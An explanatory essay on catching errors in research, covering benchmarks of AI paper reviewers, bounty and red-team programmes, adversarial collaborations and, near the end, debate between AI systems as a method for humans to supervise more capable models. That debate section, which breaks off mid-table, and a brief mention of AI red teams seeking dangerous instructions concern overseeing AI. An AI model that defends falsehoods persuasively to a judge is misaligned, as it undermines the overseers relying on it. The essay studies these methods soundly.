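The best result in Litvak's psychology test was similar, with GPT-5.5 catching 71 of the 100 planted errors. The worst system, a commercial product called Reviewer3, caught 30. Refine.ink caught 57 and cost about $50 per paper. That is $8.77 per error caught, compared with about four cents per error for GPT-5.5. Refine.ink was among the best at finding faults in study design and statistics, but among the weakest on causal inference and on whether results would generalise.

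Those scores partly reflect how hard Litvak made the test. The models found the first, very basic errors too easily, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text. One deletion removed a statement that the paper reported all its measures and exclusions, and no system asked about the missing statement.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of subjects, from econometrics to genomics. The best result came from OpenAIReview, a free system from the University of Chicago that is unrelated to OpenAI. It reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims, which helps it detect contradictions between distant sections. Running on GPT-5.5, it found 71.6% of the planted errors in 24 papers, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 with a single prompt. Reviewer3 found 26.5%, close to its score in psychology.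 It gives only a few high-priority comments per paper, which limits how many errors it can report.

OpenAIReview found 85% of the errors in experimental design but only 47% of small changes to formulas and numbers. GPT-5.5 did much better on mathematics and numbers in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues. One possible reason is that Nguyen and colleagues ran their models without the extended reasoning mode. Some of the planted errors may also not have been errors. The researchers checked 40 by hand and found that 33 were valid, five were ambiguous and two were not errors. Many of the doubtful ones were changes to numbers.

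Scores were lower in 2025. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted 713 errors, each undermining a key claim, in machine-learning papers and asked five models to list the passages most likely to be wrong. The best model, GPT-5, included the error among its top ten passages 39.1% of the time and among its top three 19.2%. Better models are probably not the only reason scores have risen since then, because the AAAI system also ran on GPT-5 and found 63.9% of its planted errors, though the two tests used different errors and scoring.

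All these detection rates are for models that now have successors. The most recent model in the tests by Litvak, Nguyen and Zubeldia was Claude Opus 4.8, which Litvak ran in June 2026.

The best systems scored well above the roughly 30% that *BMJ* reviewers scored. However, the three research teams did not test human reviewers on their altered papers, and a fatal flaw in the design of a medical trial is a different kind of error from a changed digit. The comparison is still useful for judging routine checks of numbers and consistency, which few human reviewers attempt.

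### Errors that AI reviewers invent

Detection rates mean little without a count of false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues ran each system on the unchanged copies and had a second set of automated judges assess its objections. Their "false-positive rate" is the share of a system's flags that the judges found clearly false. This is closer to one minus precision than to the share of correct claims that a system flags.

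The judges found three of Skepthical's 106 flags on the 15 unchanged astrophysics papers clearly false, and four of its 99 flags on the machine-learning papers. Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of the mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were clearly false, compared with 3% of the general objections.

Compared with a well-prompted single model, Skepthical's elaborate design mainly reduces false alarms. With a prompt of only 471 words, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical's 70.6%. But 17.1% of GPT-5.5's flags on the unchanged papers were clearly false, compared with 2.8% of Skepthical's. The results in machine learning followed the same pattern.

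These false-alarm figures are probably too low because they leave out objections that the judges considered ambiguous. The judges for general issues agreed with one another much less than those who decided whether a review had found a planted error. The researchers did not compare these verdicts with a human's.

In *SciReview* (2026), subject experts planted conceptual errors in research texts, and GPT-5.4 found an average of 62% of them. When a single false positive disqualified a run, its score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%. This strict rule makes sense if a system will act on its findings without supervision, but it is too harsh if an expert will review the findings and can dismiss a bad one in a minute.

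Authors who use AI reviewers complain about false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview on a public website, where users voted on 690 of the 27,587 comments it produced, with 407 votes in favour and 283 against. A language model sorted the downvoted comments by the likely reason for the vote. It classed 109 as false positives, 49 as trivial and 63 as correct points that the author had dismissed. Too few comments received votes to estimate the system's overall precision.

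The number of comments an AI reviewer makes is some indication of a paper's quality. When Nguyen and colleagues compared well-received conference papers with poorly received ones, OpenAIReview on GPT-5.5 made more comments on the poorly received paper in 83% of pairs. But even the well-received papers got about 16 comments each, so a long list of objections is not in itself a reason to reject a paper.

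### How scientists rated AI and human criticisms

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* provides the most detailed evidence on the quality of AI criticisms. The researchers chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, whose original manuscripts and human reviews were public. They gave the manuscripts to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model could open the supplementary files and code and search the web, but the researchers blocked the publisher's sites so that the models could not find the published papers or their reviews.

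Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews. They judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance and, unless it was insignificant, judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that passed all three tests. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

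| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

For each of the three AI reviewers, a larger share of criticisms were incorrect than for the best human reviewer. GPT-5.2 still did better overall than the best human because its correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. The other two models also did better overall, but their leads were not statistically significant.

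Two features of the study make the comparison less certain. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they disagreed about whether it was correct 14% of the time, so some of the "incorrect" criticisms are debatable. The AI reviewers could also make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made an average of 8.8. This limit may have raised the AI scores by leading the models to give only their strongest points. But in a later automated test of GPT-5.4, raising the limit to 15 did not lower the share of good criticisms.

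The scientists' comments also revealed 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers. The most common was ignorance of a field's customs. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle-physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis, but an expert explained that CERN keeps such material internal and does not expect authors to release it. Another frequent weakness was claiming that a paper lacked something it contained. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation.

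An author can easily refute the second kind of mistake by pointing to the right page. The first can be harder for an editor to dismiss, because the criticism describes the paper accurately and only someone from the field would know that it doesn't matter.

### Why good criticisms do not mean few missed errors

GPT-5.2's 60.0% is a share of the criticisms it made, whereas a detection rate is a share of the errors in the paper. If a paper has 20 faults and a reviewer makes only four criticisms, all excellent, the reviewer has still missed 16. Limiting reviews to a few points favours quality over completeness.

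A follow-up to the 45-scientist study, by the same researchers, introduced an automated benchmark that measures both. Limited to five criticisms per paper, GPT-5.4 made 3.6 on average, and 93.8% of them were correct, significant and well supported. But they covered only 26.6% of the human reviewers' criticisms that met the same standard. Raising the limit to 15 increased this coverage to 42.3%. Combining several AI reviewers would also increase it, although they often repeat one another. Coverage is not strictly a detection rate, because the human criticisms include requests for extra experiments as well as errors.

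An AI review can therefore help an author a lot if its criticisms are worth acting on. An editor also needs to know how many errors the review missed, and so should not treat the same review as clearance.

### Errors in published papers

Missed errors matter less when AI systems check published papers, because those papers have already been peer reviewed and any confirmed error is a gain. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that AI agents are proving good at finding errors in decades-old papers and reference databases. *To Err Is Human*, a study that used an AI checker on published AI papers, argues that such checks are worthwhile because later studies may build on the mistakes.

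Precision matters more when AI reviewers check published papers. An author can ignore a false objection received before publication, but a public claim that a published paper is wrong may damage the author's reputation and oblige a journal to investigate. AI reviewers' mathematical objections were often false in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, so an expert should confirm such a claim before anyone publishes it.

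## Red teams and rewards for finding errors

An ordinary referee has little to gain from finding an error. Journals rarely pay for reviews, and a referee who misses a fatal flaw seldom suffers for it, partly because few people know who reviewed the paper. A careful search can take days. The case for red teams and bounties is that people will look harder for faults if finding them is their job or earns them money. Courts rely on a similar idea when they let each side's lawyer attack the other's case, and so do proposals to have AI systems debate each other.

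Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, makes this case with a famous mistake in economics, described in Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024). In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that influenced European financial policy and lent support to austerity. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, tried to reproduce its results for a class assignment and discovered that a key calculation covered only 15 of the 20 countries it was meant to include. This and two other errors had made the conclusions look stronger than they were, although Reinhart and Rogoff maintain that their overall conclusion is sound. Elson, Hussey and colleagues argue in *ERЯOR* that most errors come to light by coincidence in this way, because peer review is not meant to find them and science rarely rewards people for finding them.

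Some critics work without any reward. On the website PubPeer, volunteers have posted more than half a million comments on published papers in 14 years, according to Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?* (2026). Journals have retracted 20,784 papers that already had comments there, with a median of ten months between the first comment and the retraction. These totals don't show that the comments caused the retractions. Volunteers also choose what they read, so a paper without comments may never have been checked, unlike one assigned to a red team.

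### How a red team works

A red team needs a mandate to find faults and independence from the author, so its members should not depend on the author for a job, a promotion or credit. They need access to whatever the work relies on, such as data and code. They also keep a record of their objections, which makes it harder for the author to ignore the inconvenient ones. Someone has to answer each objection, and someone other than the author should decide whether the answer is good enough.

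The term "red team" comes from Cold War exercises in which American officers played the Soviet, or "red", side. Intelligence agencies used the same idea to test their conclusions. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small office to argue against its prevailing assessments.

Adversarial reviewers can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess its evidence on Soviet strategic forces. Its members were deliberately chosen because they took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the agency did. Anne Cahn, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1993, compared the panel's report with what later became known. Team B had predicted that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. The panel also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines,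 but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway. A team asked to show that others have underestimated a threat can overstate it, so its objections need checking too.

Most red teams in the AI industry try to make a model do something harmful, such as explain how to build a weapon, and a transcript is usually enough to prove that they succeeded. A red team that examines a scientific claim has to show that the claim is false or unsupported, which the author may dispute. A model can resist every attempt to extract dangerous instructions and still make up a theorem, so passing the first kind of test is not evidence that its answers are true.

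### The Red Team Challenge

In 2020 the psychologists Nicholas Coles, Leo Tiokhin, Daniël Lakens and Ruben Arslan tried out a red team on a psychology study. Coles and three co-authors volunteered the manuscript, which they were about to submit to a journal. *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) describes how the organisers advertised for critics, received 22 offers and picked one at random for each of five areas: the study's subject, its design, its statistics, the reproducibility of its code, and a "wildcard". The wildcard was Tiago Lubiana, a doctoral student in bioinformatics. No journal editor had ever asked him for a review, he writes in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)* (Lubiana, 2020).

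Each critic received $200, full access to the materials, data and code, and three weeks to report errors of any kind. The organisers considered offering co-authorship instead of payment, but this would have created a conflict of interest, since a critic who was too severe might make the paper unpublishable. They also promised a donation to charity for each important error.

The team submitted 107 reports. Arslan, the neutral arbiter, read them and the authors' responses, then decided which issues counted and how serious they were. An issue that might invalidate the study's inferences earned $100 for charity, a minor problem with reproducing the results $20, and a minor problem that the authors could easily fix $10. Arslan accepted 18 separate issues as "critical" (Lakens and Tiokhin also give the figure as 19), and the donations totaled $660.

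Only five of these issues were major, so the word "critical" is somewhat misleading. Two were previously unknown limitations of the procedure for influencing participants. The other three were a poor power analysis (the calculation of how many participants a study needs), a wrongly reported statistical test in the supplement, and missing information about the sample. Coles and the co-authors decided not to submit the manuscript and began a new study to address some of the problems. A red team that had seen the plan before the experiment could have raised the same objections when they were easy to fix.

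The fees and donations came to $1,660, or $332 per major error. That is thousands of times what GPT-5.5 cost per planted error in Litvak's test, but the comparison favors the AI because many planted errors are easier to confirm than a flaw in an experimental procedure.

Lakens and Tiokhin's only firm conclusion was that a scientific red team is feasible. The organisers planted no errors and did not compare the team with ordinary referees, so the challenge did not measure what share of errors the team missed. It also can't separate the effect of the money from the effects of the explicit mandate, the access to data and the range of expertise. In interviews, the critics said that the donations had not motivated them much and that they were happy to look for errors for decent pay. This is mild evidence that paying for a checker's time matters more than paying for each error, although a bounty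 paid to the critics themselves might have had a stronger effect.

### What ERROR has found in published papers

Elson, Arslan and Ian Hussey started a larger programme, ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research), in February 2024. It borrows from the bug bounties that software companies pay to people who report security flaws, according to *ERROR*, the University of Bern's official description of the project. The programme chooses highly cited papers, mainly in psychology, and pays experts to check their data, code, statistics and citations. It has 250,000 Swiss francs (about $289,000) to review 100 papers by early 2028.

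A reviewer receives up to 1,000 francs per paper, plus a bonus that rises with the severity of the errors, to a maximum of 2,500 francs. Authors receive 250 francs for answering questions and sharing their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, the reviewer writes a report, an ERROR supervisor evaluates it, and the authors can then defend their work. ERROR then recommends anything from a small correction to a retraction, but it cannot make a journal act on this advice.

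ERROR posted its first review in May 2024, of a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel on how to measure people's ability to hold back a response. The reviewer, Russell Poldrack, explained in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* that the work differed from ordinary refereeing because it meant checking closely whether Wessel had done everything correctly, rather than criticising the design or interpretation. Poldrack found a coding mistake in a figure, relevant papers that Wessel had overlooked, and wrongly copied values. None of these affected the results, and the journal's editor decided they did not warrant a correction.

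Poldrack had rechecked only 10% of the papers in Wessel's literature review. Wessel then had trainees recheck all of them, and the trainees found more mistakes but also made new ones. Wessel also tried to calculate the chance that errors remained. The Transmitter reports a 52% chance that Wessel and a trainee had both made the same error and never caught it, while Nature reports a 96% chance that the data still contained at least one error. Both figures measure the chance that at least one error survived, so neither measures the share of errors that the checks missed.

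Progress has been slow. Elson wrote in *The ERROR project*, a 2025 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, that ERROR had published four reviews. On an even schedule, it would have published about 35 by then. Reports on at least six papers are now public, and the reviewers found one major error.

That error was in a 2018 paper by Eric Hehman and colleagues, which linked white residents' racial biases to police killings of Black people across regions of the United States. According to the *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)*, the outcome in the paper's statistical model was a difference between two proportions, which did not properly adjust for the size of the local Black population. Suppose Black people are 5% of the population and 10% of those killed in one region, and 20% of the population and 40% of those killed in another. Their share of those killed is twice their share of the population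 in both regions, but the difference is 5 percentage points in the first and 20 in the second. Anything that tends to be higher where more Black people live could then seem to predict killings.

When the reviewer used a model that handled this better, the measure of implicit racial prejudice was no longer significantly related to killings. A second measure, of how strongly people associate Black people with weapons, still was. ERROR recommended that the authors seek a correction. A bounty programme should be able to find this sort of error where a busy referee might not, because the paper's explanation sounds right and disproving it requires reanalysing the data.

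The other reports describe lesser problems. The *Error report for Lades et al. (2020)* found errors that affected a large proportion of the results, though probably only slightly, and also recommended a correction. The reviewer in the *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)* had to fix the analysis code before it would run properly, but then reproduced the main results apart from some reporting and rounding issues. The *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)*, on a study that used machine learning to predict romantic attraction, found only minor errors. The review of Philip Fernbach and colleagues' 2019 paper on genetically modified food also seems to have found only minor errors, including likely typos, judging by passages that a commenter quoted on Gelman's blog.

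One major error in six papers is not a usable estimate of how common such errors are. ERROR reviews a paper only if its authors agree, partly because it needs their data. By August 2024, it had agreement for just 17 of 134 selected papers. Authors who expect a review to go badly have good reason to refuse, and those who have lost their data can't take part, so the reviewed papers are probably more reliable than average. Wessel knew Elson from college and chose a paper without co-authors so that no junior colleague would suffer if it turned out to be wrong. ERROR also hasn't measured how many errors its reviewers miss.

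Reviewers also take risks, for which a bonus of 2,500 francs is small compensation. Nature reports that those with the right technical skills are often doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, who may harm their careers by criticising senior people.

Checkers who work from published results can do so without asking permission. *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) introduces Audit Clinical Evidence, an initiative that looks for errors and misconduct in published trials. The initiative reports 139 violations of research integrity from its first two audits. By then, 26 clinical guidelines and 94 systematic reviews had cited the flawed trials. The miss rate of these audits is also unknown, and an auditor may not get the underlying data without the trial authors' cooperation.

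### Trivial reports and abandoned searches

Paying a bounty for each error found encourages people to report anything that might count. If a report has probability *q* of being accepted, the bounty is *b* and the report costs *c* to write, then submitting it is profitable on average when *qb* > *c*. With a $100 bounty and a report that takes $20 worth of time, the chance of acceptance must be above 20%. If a language model can write the report for ten cents, the chance only has to be above 0.1%.

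Software companies already have this problem. *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, says that only 4–5% of the bugs submitted to the public bounty programmes of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment. In *From Reviewers’ Lens* (2025), by contrast, only 1,400 (14%) of the 9,942 reports that the bounty platform HackerOne had made public were invalid. But public reports are probably better than average, and a report can describe a real bug without earning a payment.

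In the Red Team Challenge, 89 of the 107 reports did not become separate critical issues. Some may have been duplicates, but Arslan, the arbiter, still had to read them all. Arbitration is therefore a large part of the work in a red team, and it grows with every report that a checker can produce with little effort.

A fine for rejected reports would discourage padding. If a rejected report cost its sender $25, a $100 bounty would be worth pursuing only when the chance of acceptance was above 20%, even if the report took no effort to write. But a fine also deters honest people who are unsure, and some subtle errors look doubtful at first even to the person who finds them. ERROR and the Red Team Challenge instead paid reviewers for their time, so those who found little still earned something.

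Bounties also affect when people stop looking for errors. Someone whose time is worth $25 an hour will give up on a $100 bounty once they expect the next error to take more than four hours to find. People find the easy errors first and leave those that would take too long to be worth the bounty. A larger bounty would keep people looking longer, but a lack of new reports would still not show that the work was sound.

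In *Bug Bounty Program*, Arslan offers a beer for finding a typo in his own research and €10 for finding a result that others cannot reproduce, with larger sums for worse errors. An earlier anonymous form, which offered no payment, had attracted one report. Such small rewards are unlikely to attract professionals, but they show readers that Arslan welcomes criticism.

A commenter on Gelman's blog suggested that an author could commit fraud by making a deliberate mistake and splitting the bounty with a friend who reports it. ERROR's organisers replied that authors cannot nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. Elson added that hiding an error in a paper and hoping the paper becomes influential would be a bad way to earn a few thousand francs. That defence depends on ERROR's slow selection of well-known papers. A programme that paid for errors in any new AI-generated text would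 be easier to exploit, because anyone could generate the errors.

### Appointed critics and real dissenters

A critic appointed to argue against a proposal is traditionally called a devil's advocate, after the Catholic official who argued against declaring a candidate a saint. An organisation can appoint one for show, then cite the exercise as proof that it considered the objections. Even if the organisation is sincere, people may discount criticism from someone whose job is to criticise.

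In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that included a real dissenter with groups in which someone had been told to play devil's advocate. The group either did not know the advocate's own opinion, knew that the advocate disagreed with the assigned argument, or knew that the advocate agreed with it. The real dissenter led people to think of more and better solutions than any of the three devil's advocates did, even the one known to believe the argument. In a companion experiment the same year, people who had heard a devil's advocate tended to come up with further arguments for their original view.

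In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Groups tended to look for information that supported the option they already preferred. Real disagreement within the group reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

These experiments measured how people think and what information they seek. None asked a group to find a false claim, so they provide no detection rate or miss rate for either kind of critic. Their results probably matter most for objections that require judgement, such as whether an experiment's procedure tests its theory, since an author can dismiss such an objection as part of the critic's job. A misreported statistical test is wrong whatever the critic's motive. For questions of judgement, it would make sense to recruit people who already doubt the claim, provided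 that someone else decides whether their objections are right. Team B's members sincerely believed that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, but their forecasts were still inaccurate.

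## Adversarial collaborations and structured debate

A red team needs someone to decide whether its objections are right. When two groups of experts disagree, each with its own theory and data, it can be hard to find a judge both accept. Instead, one side usually publishes a critique, the other replies, and both keep running their own experiments.

In the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described "angry science", in which critics typically reduce the other side's position to a caricature, refute its weakest argument and claim to have demolished the whole position. The authors under attack almost never concede anything. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer had first criticised Kahneman's work 37 years before the lecture, and their argument was still going on.

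Cory Clark, Philip Tetlock and colleagues argue in *Keep your enemies close* that contradictory claims can stay unresolved for decades because researchers choose definitions that protect their preferred theories. Registering a study in advance doesn't solve this, since researchers can register a test that their theory is likely to pass. Kahneman believed that theorists do this without noticing. Clark, Tetlock and colleagues want journals to make joint tests by opponents part of peer review.

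### How an adversarial collaboration works

The details vary, but the procedure usually has these steps:

1. The two sides write a statement of their disagreement that both accept. Sometimes this shows that they were using one word for two different things.
2. They appoint a neutral arbiter, who settles disputes about the design and keeps a record of what each side has agreed to.
3. They design a test for which their theories predict different results, and write down what each possible result would mean.
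4. They run the test or, better, have a neutral laboratory run it and analyse the data.
5. They publish together whatever the result, and state separately anything they still disagree about.

The third step is harder than it looks. Kahneman once tried to settle a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, by running a series of experiments. Treisman would agree beforehand that a certain result would contradict her theory, then find a good reason why it didn't within minutes of seeing it. Kahneman did the same when Treisman designed a test of his theory. He joked that an unwelcome result adds 15 points to a scientist's IQ. Scientists struggle to think of a way around a result they don't expect, but find it much easier once they have to explain it.

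Kahneman later worked out a protocol with Ralph Hertwig, an opponent, and Barbara Mellers, their arbiter. Under it, both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may then propose another experiment.

### Income and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. They used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey, which asked yes-or-no questions such as whether people had felt happy or worried during much of the previous day. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported no such plateau. He had prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, typically three times a day, to rate how they felt on a continuous scale. Average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, well beyond $200,000.

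Killingsworth and Kahneman collaborated, with Mellers as facilitator, on *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They began by agreeing that both findings were valid and that Killingsworth's measure was more sensitive, so the plateau had to be somewhere in his data. They suspected that it applied only to an unhappy minority and, after adjusting for inflation, predicted that it would start at about $100,000.

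They then calculated how steeply happiness rises with log income at different points in the distribution, from the least happy people upwards:

| Percentile of happiness | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 30th | 1.33 | 1.21 |

For about the least happy 15% of people, happiness stops rising at $100,000, with slopes above that income statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 85th percentile of happiness, it rises faster above $100,000 than below, which neither side had expected. The two effects partly cancel out in the average, so Killingsworth had seen a straight line.

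The collaboration also explained how each side had gone wrong. People with high incomes had given the happiest possible answer to 89% of Gallup's questions about positive feelings, so the survey could not separate the fairly happy from the very happy and in effect measured unhappiness. Killingsworth had a better measure but had looked only at averages. Both papers followed standard practice in social science, so a referee or an AI reviewer checking against it would probably have passed them.

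Two datasets now support the plateau, but only one shows the acceleration among happy people, which nobody had predicted. All these effects are small. Median happiness differs by about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Deaton took no part, and Killingsworth and colleagues warn readers not to assume that he endorses their conclusions. They also admit to some luck, since two studies rarely fit together so neatly.

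### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration, the Cogitate Consortium, ended with less agreement. It tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi and others, holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters expect that network to be towards the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene and others, holds that we become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front, broadcasts it across the brain in a sudden burst called ignition.

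Planning began in 2018 for an adversarial collaboration to test two theories of consciousness, global neuronal workspace and integrated information theory. Supporters of both theories and a neutral group agreed on the predictions and on what would count as a failure. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out what they agreed, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

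In the experiment, 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Neutral teams recorded brain activity with functional MRI in 120 participants, by measuring the brain's magnetic fields in another 102, and through electrodes inside the skull in the remaining 34, who were epilepsy patients. The analysts tuned their methods on a third of the sample and ran the final tests on the rest.

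| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | At the back: confirmed | In the prefrontal cortex: confirmed for category (such as face or object), not for identity, and mostly not for orientation |
| What happens while an image stays in view? | Sustained activity at the back: confirmed for category, not for orientation | A burst when the image appears and another when it disappears: only the first confirmed |
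| Which areas act together? | Sustained synchrony within the back of the brain: not confirmed | Brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex: not confirmed by the agreed measure, but seen with another |

The consortium considered the missing synchrony the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, and the missing second burst the most substantial challenge to workspace theory. It declared no winner and let each side publish its own interpretation alongside the results.

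Each side played down its own failure. Tononi's side said that sparse electrodes quite possibly explained the missing synchrony. The patients had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas relevant to this prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Dehaene (2026), in the lecture *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, said that the second burst was not a core prediction of workspace theory. Participants had probably stopped paying attention to the image before it disappeared, so they would not have consciously noticed the change. The protocol allowed this reply because it predicted a second burst only if people consciously noticed that the image had gone. The experiment did not measure whether they noticed.

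Kahneman had predicted in his lecture that the theorists in these consciousness projects would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously. But Dehaene, Melloni and two colleagues tested Dehaene's explanation for the missing second burst. They measured how much an image slowed people down on a second task, as it should if it occupies their conscious attention. People slowed down a lot when an image appeared, even if it was irrelevant, but hardly at all when it disappeared. This result supports Dehaene's explanation, and Kahneman's protocol allows for this sort of follow-up experiment.

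Outsiders objected more fiercely than the participants did. The New York Times (2025) reports that Hakwan Lau, who has a rival theory, reviewed the paper for *Nature* and doubted that the project tested the theories meaningfully. Lau then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, which called integrated information theory pseudoscience and argued that the experiment had not tested its fundamental claims. Tononi and colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". The criticism of the test was partly justified, since Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly. They tested claims about where and when brain activity occurs, and a theorist can revise those claims without giving up the core.

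Other theories share some of these predictions. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, conclude that a failed prediction counts against every theory that makes it, so a test can challenge several theories without helping to choose between them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another collaboration, Intrepid, adds that searching for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to a compromise about something peripheral.

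Intrepid is trying to leave less room for argument over its results. According to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, it will compare the theories' registered predictions using a statistical scheme chosen in advance. But *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out that each project takes years and a lot of money to test a few of the field's more than two dozen theories.

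### A disagreement about the risk from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute applied the method to a question that no experiment can settle soon. Its 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes a collaboration in April and May 2023 between 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly forecasters with strong track records, put it at 0.12%. They exchanged arguments and looked for near-term events that would change their estimates, but neither group moved much towards the other.

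The institute found that the two groups disagreed partly because they had different expectations about the long-term future of AI and different views about who had the burden of proof. The sceptics thought that such an unusual prediction needed very strong evidence, while the concerned group thought that building systems more capable than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise. Lack of information was not the main reason, because each group had heard the other's arguments and evidence.

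To raise their estimate from 0.12% to 20%, a person would need evidence about 200 times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Few events before 2030 could be that informative. A collaboration of this kind can identify why the two sides disagree, but outsiders can't use it to determine which side is wrong.

### How often participants change their minds

The best evidence is a survey by Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 of the projects. When asked whether they or their opponents had changed their views, about 34% described a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that each theory held under different conditions.

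No respondent said that the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough. Every respondent came from a published or nearly published project, so the true rate of changed minds may well be lower. Isch and colleagues also relied on what respondents remembered instead of measuring their beliefs before and after.

Participants still valued the experience. None thought the work was worse than their usual research, most thought it was better, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them with reservations. They advised choosing a reasonable opponent, involving a trusted arbiter and writing everything down.

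Kahneman came to think that changing the participants' minds was the wrong goal. All three of his experimental collaborations had messy results that contradicted both sides. He considered this useful because each side had exposed weaknesses that the other would not have looked for. Readers with no theory to defend can then judge for themselves. The joint record of predictions and results is therefore more useful for checking claims than the participants' stated conclusions.

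### Debate between AI systems

An adversarial collaboration can take years, but debate between AI systems applies a similar idea to a single claim in minutes. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one, because an honest debater only has to point to one false step and the judge only has to check that step.

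Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong while the judge asks questions. This resembles asking a chatbot for advice. Comparing debate with a judge who answers without help is a stricter test.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of earlier debate experiments as mixed. Debate worked best when the debaters could read and quote a text that the judge could not see. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions about short stories. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help, and weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks and found that, when the debaters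 had no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Carro and colleagues tested debate on people who started with false beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The experiments had 507 human participants, and about half in each condition started with a false general belief about the subject.

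The table shows the share of judges who chose the true statement. The AI judges in it received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
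| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

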